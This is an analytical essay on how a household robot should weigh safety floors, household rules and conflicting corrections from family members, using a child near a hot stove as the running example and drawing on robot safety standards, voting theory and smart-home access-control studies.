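Five features might justify imposing a rule on people who reject it: the harm falls on someone else, the person at risk can't consent, the harm is irreversible, the danger is a physical fact rather than a matter of taste, or the law requires the rule. The table applies them to the child at the stove, a kitchen knife left within the child's reach, an adult who picks up hot pans with a folded tea towel instead of oven gloves when nobody else is nearby, and wearing shoes indoors.

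| Test | Child near a lit stove | Knife within a child's reach | Adult without oven gloves | Shoes indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on someone else | yes | yes | no | usually no harm |
| Person at risk can't consent | yes | yes | no | usually nobody at risk |
| Harm can be irreversible | yes | yes | yes, in a bad accident | no |
| Danger is a physical fact | yes | yes | yes | usually not |
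| Law requires the rule | seldom specifically | seldom specifically | hardly ever | no |

Harm to others is the most familiar reason for restricting what people do, but on its own it would justify too many restrictions. The smell of frying fish and the draught from an open door both bother other people. Other adults can also accept a risk. If B knows that the oil spits and stands next to C anyway, C has not obviously wronged B.

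The consent test covers that case, since a four-year-old can't knowingly accept the risk of a burn. But a four-year-old can't consent to a haircut either, so the test only matters when there is a serious danger. Parents routinely consent for their children, for instance to a vaccination or a climbing frame, so if C is the child's parent, C might say that learning to cook is worth a small risk. This is a reasonable argument for letting the child stir cold batter at the counter, or even stand 0.8 m from a pan of warm milk, but a poor one for allowing boiling oil within arm's reach, because the child gains little from being that close and could be badly burned.

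Irreversibility matters particularly for a robot that learns from corrections. If it over-salts the soup, someone complains and it does better next time, but a correction after a child is severely burned comes too late for that child. Irreversibility isn't a sufficient test, though, because a broken heirloom is irreversible too. The harm must also be severe. Even then, the test can't override an adult's choice to take a risk that nobody else shares, such as climbing a mountain.

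Physical fact rules out most arguments about shoes. (If someone comes home from a job with lead dust on their soles and a baby crawls on the floor, the shoes become a physical danger, and the answers in the table change.) However, a limit is never purely a fact. Let $p(d)$ be the chance of a burn during an hour of cooking with the child at distance $d$, and suppose that it falls as $d$ grows. If $\epsilon$ is the highest chance that someone will accept, that person's limit is

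$$d^{*}=\min\{d: p(d)\le\epsilon\}.$$

A and C may have different limits because they disagree about $p$ or about $\epsilon$. Better evidence could settle only the disagreement about $p$.

Laws bind people partly because a public body made them and people can contest them in public, which isn't true of a setting that an engineer chose. But few laws set a distance between children and stoves, and laws vary by country. A legal requirement is enough reason for a manufacturer to build in a rule, but the lack of one doesn't show that a danger is acceptable.

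None of the first four tests is enough by itself, but together they make a fairly strong case for binding everyone. A rule should bind everyone if it prevents severe, lasting physical harm to someone who has not accepted the risk or cannot accept it. The rules about the stove and the knife meet this standard. A rule that adults wear gloves meets it only if a dropped pan would scald someone else, and a rule about shoes in an ordinary home does not meet it.

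These tests support the rule "keep small children out of reach of hot oil" much better than they support any particular distance. Someone still has to choose a distance, and there is some reason to take it from a source with no stake in the family's argument. One candidate is the three feet given in American fire-safety advice, though that advice is for human cooks and the same distance may not suit a robot.

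### Layers of rules

A robot could represent these distinctions in layers. The bottom layer contains safety rules that nobody in the home may loosen. Household rules form the next layer and can only add restrictions. Personal rules can add further restrictions or lift a household rule, but they can lift one only where the danger falls on the person who lifts it.

For each state $s$, let $U(s)$ be the set of actions that the floor permits and $H(s)$ the set that the household rules permit. For the person $i$ who is instructing the robot, let $T_i(s)$ be the actions that $i$ additionally forbids and $L_i(s)$ the actions that $i$ wants to allow despite a household rule. Finally, let $O_i(s)$ be the actions that endanger $i$ and nobody else, including actions that endanger nobody. The robot may then choose from

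$$P_i(s)=U(s)\cap\Big(H(s)\cup\big(L_i(s)\cap O_i(s)\big)\Big)\setminus T_i(s).$$

Everything in $P_i(s)$ is also in $U(s)$, whatever the family enters for the other sets. Therefore, no combination of household and personal rules can permit an action that the floor forbids.

Suppose the safety floor prohibits the robot from cooking while the child is within 0.9 m of the stove. The household has agreed on 1.0 m, and that the robot should not hand anyone a hot pan unless they are wearing gloves. A still prefers 1.5 m, and C dislikes gloves.

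| What the robot might do | Floor | Household rules | Personal rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook for C with the child at 0.8 m | forbid | forbid | C's wish has no effect | forbidden |
| Cook for C with the child at 0.95 m | permits | forbid | C can't lift the rule, because the child is at risk | forbidden |
| Cook for A with the child at 1.2 m | permits | permit | A forbids it | forbidden |
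| Cook for C with the child at 1.2 m | permits | permit | C adds nothing | permitted |
| Hand C a hot pan, with C alone and without gloves | permits | forbid | C lifts the rule | permitted |
| Hand C the same pan with B at C's elbow | permits | forbid | C can't lift the rule, because B is at risk too | forbidden |

The formula assumes that one person is in charge. If A and C both give instructions while the child is at 1.2 m, the robot also needs a precedence rule.

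$O_i(s)$ is the hardest set to work out, because the robot has to predict who could get hurt. A grease fire that starts in C's pan can spread to a neighbour's flat. When the robot is unsure, it seems sensible for it to assume that others are at risk, which keeps the household rule in force. The child shouldn't be able to lift any safety rule. A sixteen-year-old might have a small set $L_i$, since adolescents themselves mostly accept parental authority over prudential matters.

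The minimum safety rules must also leave the robot at least one permitted action in every situation, and stopping isn't always safe. If the robot stops while frying, the oil keeps heating. Carole Franklin, head of standards development at the American automation association A3, explains in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that a two-legged robot can fall over when it loses power because it has to balance. If such a robot is holding a saucepan, cutting its power near a child may be the worst choice available.

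A forbidden set restricts only the robot's own actions, so a rule against placing knives within the child's reach doesn't help if C left the knife there. To cover that case, the floor could forbid the robot from continuing another task while it sees a knife within the child's reach. The robot would then be allowed only to move the knife or alert an adult.

### Who sets the floor now

Most of today's minimum safety rules come from technical standards and product law. The main international standard for home robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed it in 2020 and has since marked it for revision. It covers mobile servant robots, among others, and sets requirements for reducing the risks of the hazards it describes to "an acceptable level". For collisions, ISO notes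 that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed when it published the standard.

The British standards body BSI tells consumers that manufacturers who follow the 2014 standard should assess the hazards of each robot model, including wrong autonomous decisions. BSI also says that the standard does not cover ethical issues. An assessment of a model can account for children in general, but not for a particular four-year-old who has just learned to climb onto a chair.

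ISO has been preparing a second edition of ISO 13482. It registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and its catalogue lists the draft as in the approval phase. Intertek's webinar notice, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to a 2026 edition, but the notice is not evidence that the edition has been published.

An earlier public draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), makes the manufacturer and the supplier responsible for meeting its safety requirements. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact the manufacturer permits, so the definition does not depend on whether the person touched agrees. The draft has separate clauses on autonomous decisions, robots with several command devices, and unauthorised use. A command device lets a user control the robot, which is different from setting the limits on everyone's control.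 Robot vacuum cleaners fall outside the draft because other standards cover them.

The new edition may not help much at the stove. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update addresses hazard identification, risk assessment and different use scenarios, but sets no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for the complexities of people working with robots. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology-policy researcher in South Korea, considers this a problem. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

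Standards are not laws, but Franklin argues that the market makes companies comply with them once customers or regulators demand certification. The European Union also has a law, the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023), most of which will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, says the regulation's requirements are aimed at manufacturers and other businesses such as importers, and that harmonised standards supply most of the technical detail.

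According to a European Parliament summary, the Regulation requires an outside body to assess certain products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define this phrase. A safety filter that adjusts itself to A's and C's demonstrations might well qualify, while one that only stores a number A typed in might not. The layered design could make assessment easier, since an outside body could examine a fixed floor once and the learning would take place above it, but regulators would have to accept separating the two.

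The Regulation also provides for a supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery. According to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm-machinery industry, the supervisor receives alerts from the machine and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. A parent with a stop button has roughly the same power to intervene, but that power doesn't settle who may change the rule that made the machine act.

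Written rule sets cover everyday hazards more fully than most machine standards do. Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test cases for semantic safety, which means avoiding harm in ways that require understanding the scene. The paper also describes robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in plain language. The researchers have AI models work from data, imagining undesirable situations and summarising rules that would prevent them, rather than writing general laws from the top down themselves. An automated process then amends the rules to improve their alignment rate on the benchmark.

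The researchers found that these automatic amendments tend to make a constitution more general. That suits a floor, which has to work in homes its writers have never seen, but household rules need to be specific. A family could presumably edit a list of sentences more easily than a neural network. However, the amendments in the paper are guided by a benchmark rather than by a family, and an editable list would still need marks showing which sentences a family may change.

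A Chinese proposal comes closest to setting minimum rules while leaving room for personal choice. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) describes a plan by China's industry ministry for a mandatory standard for humanoid robots. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot, whatever its user preferred. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance, and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. These choices concern the user's own body and feelings, so the consent test would leave them to the user. The proposal does not offer a comparable choice about risks to other members of a household, and it is not yet in force.

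### Objections to a fixed floor

A manufacturer's floor may reflect the fear of lawsuits more than the danger. A company that sets the distance at 3 m will rarely be held liable for a burn, while the household is left with a robot that can't cook in a small kitchen. Competition could also have the opposite effect, leading companies to set the floor so low that it never annoys a customer. A partial remedy is to require the manufacturer to publish what harm each rule in the floor prevents and whom it protects. Any rule that fails the tests should be a default setting, which the household can change. Publishing the reasons wouldn't remove the company's incentives, but it would let outsiders distinguish rules that protect children from rules that protect the company from lawsuits.

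Safe practice also differs between children and between cultures. A distance that suits a four-year-old is far too large for a twelve-year-old who bakes every weekend. A footnote in the ISO draft says that engineers must consider whether some of the measurements it relies on are relevant to elderly people and children.

A floor can allow for this if it fixes a method instead of a number. If a child moves at speed $v$, the robot needs time $t$ to make the pan safe, and the child can reach a distance $r$, then the child must be at least

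$$d=vt+r$$

away when the robot starts to react. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $t$ is half a second and $r$ is 0.5 m. A child who stands still needs 0.5 m, one who walks at 1 m/s needs 1.0 m, and one who runs at 2 m/s needs 1.5 m. These happen to be the limits of C, B and A, who may simply have different pictures of how the child behaves in the kitchen. The same formula could apply in every home and give a different distance in each. It covers only a child reaching for the pan, not splashes or spills.

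Cultural differences are harder to handle with a formula, because they may concern what a child ought to learn and how much risk that is worth. They are a good reason to have few universal rules. Poverty raises a separate difficulty, because in a one-room home the child has nowhere else to be, and strict universal rules may mean that the robot never cooks. An adult will then cook with the child just as close, so the rules will protect the manufacturer but not the child. A robot that keeps pans on the back burner and turns the handles inwards may do more good there than one that won't cook.

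A strict floor may also lead people to switch the robot off or disable the filter, so the strictest floor is not always the safest. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a 1.5 m floor prevents 90% of burns when on but families leave it on only half the time, while a 0.9 m floor prevents 70% when on and stays on 90% of the time. If burns are spread evenly over cooking time, the strict floor prevents 45% of them and the looser one 63%. A manufacturer should therefore find out how often people disable the floor before tightening it.

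Explanations might make a safety floor easier to accept. In interviews with mothers, fathers and adolescents, *Sources of parent-adolescent conflict* found that how parents used reasons helped explain how often families had conflicts, even after accounting for the parents' rules and the matters they regulated. This is a correlation within families and may not apply to robots. But if a robot says "the oil is at 180 degrees and she can reach the handle", C can at least check this and move the pan.

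## Whose correction should take precedence?

Even when nobody may loosen the minimum safety limits, people can disagree about what to require beyond them. Suppose the child is 1.2 m from the stove, A calls "stop", and C answers "carry on". The robot needs a precedence rule to decide whose limit or correction applies when two conflict.

### Eight rules at one stove

At least eight precedence rules are plausible. To compare them, suppose that B bought the robot, C is minding the child, A has the most practice in supervising the robot, and C spoke last. The limits in the table do not account for the floor.

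| Precedence rule | Limit | Best argument for it | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest limit | 1.5 m (A's) | It breaks nobody's constraint. | One parent wants the kitchen door shut and the other wants it open, and neither demand is the stricter one. |
| Owner or administrator | 1.0 m (B's) | Everyone knows in advance who decides and who answers for the result. | B is at work and can't see that the child has climbed onto a chair. |
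| Adult responsible for the child | 0.5 m (C's) | C is watching the child and will have to act if something goes wrong. | A walks in, and A and C each assume that the other is now watching. |
| Person at risk | none | The person who would get hurt has the most at stake. | A four-year-old can't judge the danger and may want to come closer. |
| Most competent demonstrator | 1.5 m (A's) | A skilled person makes fewer mistakes. | The person who handles the robot best may know little about small children. |
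| Latest speaker | 0.5 m (C's) | The newest instruction may reflect the newest information. | A and C keep contradicting each other, and the robot keeps stopping and starting. |
| Average | 1.0 m | Everybody's limit affects the result. | One person can shift it by exaggerating. |
| Median | 1.0 m (B's) | A majority prefers it to any other limit. | The others outvote the one person who knows that the pan has a loose handle. |

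With the child 1.2 m away, the robot would stop under two of these rules and carry on under five. If A had paid for the robot, the owner's rule would set the distance at 1.5 m, although the child would be in the same danger.

If the robot has to defer to one person, the adult minding the child probably has the best claim. But the adult in charge changes many times a day, often without anyone saying so. When another adult walks in, the robot could ask who is watching the child and keep to the stricter of the two adults' limits until someone answers.

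The person at risk has a stronger claim to precedence if they are an adult. If B is standing next to a pan that spits, B should decide how close the robot may bring it. A four-year-old can't set a distance, but the robot could still treat "it's too hot" as a reason to stop.

The average and median in the table are calculated with one value per person. Using one value per demonstration instead (nine from A, four from B and one from C) would give an average of 1.29 m and a median of 1.5 m.

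### Which rules reward exaggeration?

People who know how the robot combines their limits may misstate those limits. Suppose each person is happier the closer the final limit is to their own.

| What people claim | Average | Median | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: A 1.5 m, B 1.0 m, C 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| C claims 0 m | 0.83 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| A claims 3 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 3.0 m |

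If the robot uses the average, C gains by claiming 0 m, and A can get exactly 1.5 m by claiming 3 m. If both exaggerate, the average is 1.33 m, and B has to claim 0 m to bring it back to 1.0 m. If claims must lie between 0 and 3 m, nobody can then do better by changing their claim. The limit is again 1.0 m, but the robot now has a false record for all three people.

Exaggeration is more dangerous if the robot learns limits from demonstrations. To demonstrate a limit of 0 m, C would have to let the robot cook while the child touched the stove. If the robot averaged everyone's limits, doing this would move the result closer to the limit C wants.

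The median gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. A wants more than 1.0 m, so asking for an even higher limit does not change the median, and asking for less than 1.0 m could only lower it. The same is true of C in reverse, and B already has the limit B wants. The economist Duncan Black showed that the median also beats any other limit in a majority vote. Here B and C prefer 1.0 m to 1.5 m, and A and B prefer it to 0.5 m.

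Taking the strictest limit also gives people no reason to exaggerate. A gets 1.5 m by telling the truth and would get a worse result by claiming more. B and C can't bring the limit below A's 1.5 m, and claiming more than that would move it further from what they want.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, connected the two rules in a theorem about choices along a line. The theorem assumes that each person has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. It covers voting rules in which people name only their favourite. If such a rule treats all voters alike, never picks a point when everyone would prefer another, and never rewards a false claim, then it must choose the median of the named points and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters.

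With three people, the robot can add two fixed ballots of its own. If it puts both at 3 m, the five ballots are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 3 and 3 m, and the middle one is 1.5 m, the strictest of the three people's limits. If it puts both at 0 m, the result is their most permissive limit, and if it puts one at each end, the result is their ordinary median. Saporiti (2007), in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*, reached a similar result for another kind of ordered preference. The rules that meet the paper's conditions always pick the claim at a fixed rank, such as the highest or the middle one.

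Fixed ballots are particularly useful in a home with two parents, because two limits have no middle one. Adding one fixed ballot creates a middle limit and, unlike averaging, doesn't bring back the incentive to exaggerate. If the parents are A and C and the fixed ballot is the fire-safety advice's 0.91 m, the result is 0.91 m, and neither parent can move it closer to their own limit by lying. If the parents are A and B, who both want more than 0.91 m, the result is B's 1.0 m.

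These results depend on what people want. Suppose C wants the child close in order to teach her to cook but, if that isn't possible, would rather have her well out of the way than 1.0 m away. C could then get a better result by falsely claiming 1.5 m, which would raise the median to 1.5 m. C could also invite two relaxed friends to vote.

### Anyone may tighten, few may loosen

The rules so far treat "stop" and "carry on" alike. Under an asymmetric rule, anyone may tighten a limit at once, but only some people may loosen it. If the current limit is $\ell$ and person $i$ asks for $x$, the new limit is

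$$\ell'=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } i \text{ may loosen limits,}\\ \max(\ell,x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose A and B are parents who may loosen limits, and C is an uncle who may not. The limit starts at 1.0 m. A babysitter asks for 2.0 m and gets it immediately. C asks for 0.5 m, but the limit doesn't change. A comes home and sets it to 1.5 m.

The main reason for the asymmetry is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the person calling "stop" is right about the danger, $H$ the harm if the robot wrongly carries on, and $W$ the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when $pH>(1-p)W$, or

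$$p>\frac{W}{W+H}.$$

If a burn is 999 times as bad as a ruined dinner, the robot should stop whenever the chance that the warning is right is above one in a thousand. A passing visitor's "stop" easily meets that threshold. To continue, the robot would have to be almost certain that there was no danger, and one person's "carry on" rarely provides that certainty.

The asymmetric rule also tolerates mistakes about who is speaking. The robot doesn't need to know who said "stop", because it would obey anyone. It needs to identify people only when they ask it to loosen a limit, and by then it has usually stopped and has time to check.

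Much still depends on whether one parent can loosen a limit alone or both must agree. If either can do it alone, B can lower the limit to 1.0 m and A can raise it again, so the limit once more depends on who spoke last. If both must agree, the stricter parent's limit stands. That seems acceptable for a few minutes of cooking but less so as a rule that lasts for years. The parents could follow the stricter limit for now and settle the lasting one later, for instance with the median and a fixed ballot.

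The robot should also treat a stop differently from a lasting limit when a child gives the order. A four-year-old who discovers that "stop" freezes the robot will probably say it again for fun. The robot can obey each time without recording a new limit, and an adult can restart it.

The rule works only when one correction is tighter than the other, and in the argument over the kitchen door neither is. It also assumes that the robot can stop safely, so a robot told to "stop" while frying should make the pan safe and not just stand still.

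### When restrictions pile up

If anyone can add a restriction but few people can remove one, restrictions will accumulate. For example, a grandmother might forbid the robot to use the oven after dark, a babysitter might forbid frying, and a cautious friend might forbid knives. Each restriction might be reasonable when it is added, but after a few years the robot may be allowed to do very little.

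A single limit wouldn't rise very fast as more people taught the robot. If people's limits follow a bell curve with an average of 1.2 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the strictest of three people would have a limit averaging about 1.45 m, and the strictest of 20 about 1.76 m. Separate restrictions would limit the robot much more. If each one rules out a tenth of the cooking that the others still allow, 10 restrictions leave 35% of the cooking and 20 leave 12%.

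Restrictions can expire, though. If people add the same 20 restrictions evenly over a year and each lasts a month, only one or two are in force at a time, and 81 to 90% of the cooking remains possible. A stop might last until the end of the task, a guest's limit until the guest leaves, and a resident's limit for a month unless somebody renews it.

A restriction may expire while the reason for it still holds. If the babysitter forbade frying because the child had started to pull at pan handles, the child may still be doing it a month later. Before a safety restriction expires, the robot should therefore tell the people responsible for the child why it was added and ask whether that reason still applies.

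People could also use restrictions to control one another. Someone might forbid the robot to cook for a partner and call it a safety measure. This is a good reason to let outsiders and other adults tighten only rules that protect someone from physical harm, and to let C decide about risks that endanger only C.

### A robot that obeys the mother

In 2021 the robotics conference RO-MAN held a competition to design an ethical robot that fetches things in a simulated home. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes the household as a single mother who works as a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The home also contains alcohol and the mother's handgun. Seven teams tried the challenge, but only one, a group of four graduate students from the University of Toronto, submitted a full solution. They named their team JEDI and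 their robot JEEVES.

JEEVES acted on the mother's behalf and did only what she would accept. If the boyfriend asked for a beer, the robot refused unless the mother requested it herself, and it delivered no alcohol while she was out. Preventing harm came before obedience. When the daughter wanted chocolate brought to the baby, the robot refused because the dog was in the same room.

The organisers then polled 172 people, mostly in the United States. According to Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021), about 43% thought the solution was effective, and most of the others were undecided. About 60% disliked the assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. A smaller share thought the daughter's or the boyfriend's view should count.

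The competition's judges found three cases that the design didn't handle well. The mother might have a long-term girlfriend who had bought the robot with her. The mother might be drunk and make a bad decision. Or an armed thief might break in, and the daughter might need the gun to defend herself, but the robot would give it only to the mother. The last case is also a problem for the asymmetric rule, which assumes that refusing is the safe choice.

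The poll is weak evidence for any particular alternative. People judged one design for an invented household, so their dislike of the mother's authority doesn't show whose authority they would have preferred. More of them valued privacy than physical safety. Robohub suggests this may be because they didn't believe a home robot could hurt anyone.

### Who controls a smart home?

The question of who has authority arose in smart homes before it arose with home robots. In the largest study covered here, *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) surveyed 425 Americans online about 22 things people can do with home devices, such as switching on lights or starting a robotic lawn mower. Each participant considered one of these and chose, for each of six kinds of people, whether they should be able to do it always, sometimes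 or never.

Averaged over the 22 capabilities, 93.5% of respondents would always allow a spouse access, compared with 18.1% for a visiting family member, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for an eight-year-old child and 0.7% for a neighbour. For the eight-year-old, 69.4% chose "never". Respondents gave a 16-year-old significantly more access than the eight-year-old for 12 of the 17 capabilities that applied to both.

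Participants often justified a spouse's access by saying that partners should be equal, and some worried that a system that wrongly refused a spouse would look like distrust. These answers count against a rule that names one partner as the owner, but the questionnaire didn't cover what should happen when the two disagree.

The answers about babysitters give some support for giving precedence to the adult responsible for the child. Respondents generally gave visiting relatives slightly more access than babysitters, but they did the opposite for live video from a camera in the home. 57.1% would never allow a visiting relative to watch, compared with 33.3% for a babysitter, whose job is to look after the child. Only about 20 people judged each capability, so this difference could be partly chance.

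People's behaviour also differs from their questionnaire answers. In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) built a phone app that could restrict devices by person, role or location. It could also let a restricted person use a device while an authorised person was nearby, or send the restricted person's request to someone with more authority. Nineteen participants in seven Seattle-area households used the app for about a month.

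Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive setting. Only one household, a flat of three roommates, kept any restrictions. They restricted the lights in their bedrooms, and none of them ever tried to switch on another's light. The most common explanation was trust, as people relied on what was normal in their home and didn't expect others to misuse the devices.

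Authority in these homes didn't always match family roles. One woman gave her husband a child's level of access because he had caused confusion by pairing some devices several times. Zeng and Roesner also cite earlier research in which the most technically skilled members of a household had the most control over its devices. A home robot could easily end up giving precedence to the most technically skilled person's corrections, even though nobody had chosen that rule.

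In another household, a woman noticed that the voice assistant bypassed the app's restrictions and used it to give her mother-in-law control without installing the app. Similarly, if the robot at the stove took spoken orders without recognising the speaker, it could not stop C from loosening A's limit.

*KRATOS* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2019) resolves such conflicts automatically. It ranks parents first, then other adults, guests and children. When two people make incompatible demands, the higher-ranked person's demand takes precedence, but if they rank equally, the system proposes an average. For example, if one wants the thermostat between 60 and 70 °F and the other between 75 and 80 °F, it suggests 67 to 75 °F. If they don't both accept, someone of higher rank or an administrator decides.

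Kratos treats overlapping demands, such as limits at a stove, differently from those that don't overlap. Suppose A permits cooking when the child is at least 1.5 m away, and C permits it at 0.5 m or more. If A and C have equal rank, the system adopts the range both permit, which begins at 1.5 m, so the strictest limit applies. If C outranks A, C's range applies unless C accepts the shared one. A guest's worry about the child would then have no effect without the owner's consent, whereas under the asymmetric rule it would take effect at once.

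For two parents who disagree about the kitchen door, the proposed average would presumably be a half-open door, which lets the child in.

Sikder and colleagues tested Kratos with 43 smart-home users in 14 groups, who chose roles and entered their own demands. They report a 100% success rate in their detailed results, which cover 219 sets of demands, 185 of them with some conflict or restriction. A set counted as a success if the system produced settings it could enforce. The researchers left it to a later study to find out whether people find the system usable and acceptable in their own homes.

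### Children, guests and people in care

Ranking people by their place in a family doesn't work well when housemates aren't a family. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* points out that every participating resident in such a home counts as a primary user, which makes negotiation harder. Three flatmates who bought the robot together can't use the owner's rule, but they could use the median or follow whoever is at risk.

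Two recent benchmarks for robots give less weight to rank. One of them, *RobotValues* (2026), presents household robots with conflicts between human values. Under its instructions for writing scenes, a person counts as a stakeholder only if the decision materially affects them, so a resident who is merely elsewhere in the house doesn't count, but a guest standing next to the stove presumably does.

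*LUDIUS* (2026) tests how robots behave among people. When requests conflict, the robot should name the people affected or the rule at stake, then propose a compromise, suggest an order for the requests, or refuse. It fails if it only carries out one side's request. If A has asked for scissors and B picks up the only pair, the robot should mention that A had asked for them. This approach is sensible for scissors, but when A calls "stop" over hot oil, the robot should make the pan safe before proposing a compromise.

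Unlike small children, adults who receive care have a right to make their own decisions, but others may be responsible for keeping them safe. *Situated Participatory Design* asked caregivers in assisted living about a robot that served residents. All of them wanted some supervision of the robot, but they also thought residents should be able to make requests. They noted that even ordinary care has no clear way to balance a resident's wishes against care needs.

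*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports interviews with residents, relatives, care staff and others. All the groups agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before care, for instance when someone doesn't want to go to a therapy session. But one answer made an exception, putting safety first when staff might be unable to find a resident afterwards.

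Authority can also shift over time. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) studied how adults with and without cognitive impairment viewed an AI agent in the home. Older adults wanted to control it while they were healthy and to hand control to their caregivers as they declined. Early decline is likely to be the hardest time, because caregivers also want control by then. If a grandfather in the stove example begins to forget pans on the burner, a robot with a fixed list of who may loosen limits will keep obeying him, while one that changes the list on its own judgement could take away his authority too soon. He could decide in advance who should take over and when.

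The asymmetric rule suits people in care better than a strict ranking, because a resident can always stop the robot without holding any rank. It works less well when someone else's restriction affects only the resident. For example, a relative who visits twice a year should not be able to stop the robot from bringing a competent adult hot tea.

### From lights and locks to hot oil

Most of the smart-home findings concern devices that rarely injure anyone. Households can rely on trust to manage these devices because people soon notice a mistake, such as a roommate switching off the wrong light, and can undo it. Trust is less adequate for a robot that could burn someone, because a burn can't be undone and two parents who trust each other may still set different safety limits.

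Both main smart-home studies suggest that people want tighter control as the stakes rise. Participants in the questionnaire by He and colleagues were widely permissive only about lights and music. Of those who would never let an eight-year-old set rules for the lawn mower, 70.6% said it would be a major inconvenience if the system allowed it by mistake, and one wrote that the mower could harm the child. Several of Zeng and Roesner's participants saw no need to restrict lights but wanted restrictions on cameras when guests or children were around. Zeng and Roesner say they can't tell whether people would have used more restrictions on more sensitive devices, since the participants chose their own devices and were likely to come from cooperative homes.

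It therefore seems reasonable to apply the finding that people want to limit what children and visitors can do, and to expect them to want this more strongly when a robot handles hot oil. The finding that households do well without any restrictions is much harder to apply. Neither study tested what happens when two adults of equal standing disagree about a physical danger, as A and C do.

The findings about locks show that a refusal is not always harmless. Among people who thought that someone should always be able to check whether a door was locked, 63.9% of answers rated a wrongful refusal as a major inconvenience, mostly because respondents feared getting locked out. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (Huang, Chaki and colleagues, 2023) gives a more serious example, in which a conflict between devices disables a sprinkler during a fire. Similarly, if someone told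 a cooking robot never to touch the stove while the child was in the kitchen, the robot would have to leave a burning pan alone whenever the child was there.

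## How can a robot settle a conflict between rules while it works?

Rules can conflict even when everyone in the household agrees on them. For example, a family may have agreed that the robot stops cooking when the child comes close and that it never lets a pan burn. If the child walks in while caramel is on the stove, the robot has a second or two to act. Researchers have proposed computing an answer by weighing the rules, weighing the reasons behind them, or working out which rules to drop. Engineers could also give the rules as text to a general-purpose AI model and let it choose. The evidence on all of these methods comes from simulations, calculations and generated test cases, not from households.

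### Weighted norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, describe each norm as a pair $\langle w,\varphi\rangle$. The weight $w$ is a positive number that measures how much the norm matters. The formula $\varphi$ states the norm in linear temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens over time. It has operators for "at the next step" ($\mathbf{X}$), "at some future step" ($\mathbf{F}$), "at every step from now on" ($\mathbf{G}$) and "until" ($\mathbf{U}$). With $\neg$ for "not" and $\rightarrow$ for "if … then", A's rule at the stove becomes

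$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{childWithin1.5m}\rightarrow\neg\,\text{cooking}).$$

A formula that begins with $\mathbf{G}$ is false for good after a single breach. If a breach is unavoidable, every plan has the same zero chance of satisfying all the norms, so a robot that only tried to maximise that chance would have no reason to prefer a careful plan to a reckless one. Kasenberg and Scheutz get around this by letting the robot suspend a norm for one step at a time. The robot then treats that step as if it had not happened, as far as the norm is concerned, and incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The total violation cost is

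$$\text{Viol}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i}w_i\,x_{i,t},$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is 1 if the robot suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ makes later costs count for less. Before it starts work, the robot computes a policy that keeps the expected cost as low as possible, given the probabilities of what may happen next. Any other goal, such as finishing the job quickly, comes into play only among the actions that this policy allows.

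Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. It had up to four norms.

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Avoid damage to the robot | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

When the robot has only the cleaning norm, it can't satisfy it at every step, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot occasionally suspends the norm to recharge, since a flat battery would force it to suspend the norm forever.

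In another scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but dries up in three steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is $1+0.99+0.9801\approx2.97$ for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits, and cleans the other room if that room needs cleaning.

Broken glass is more serious. The person has a 12.5% chance of walking into the room at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least $1+0.125\times40{,}000=5{,}001$. The robot vacuums it up despite the resulting damage, for a penalty of 200.

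In the last scenario, the robot can also warn the person, who is on the phone. Interrupting the call has an expected penalty of about 4, and then leaving the glass on the floor forever adds $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The total of about 104 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass.

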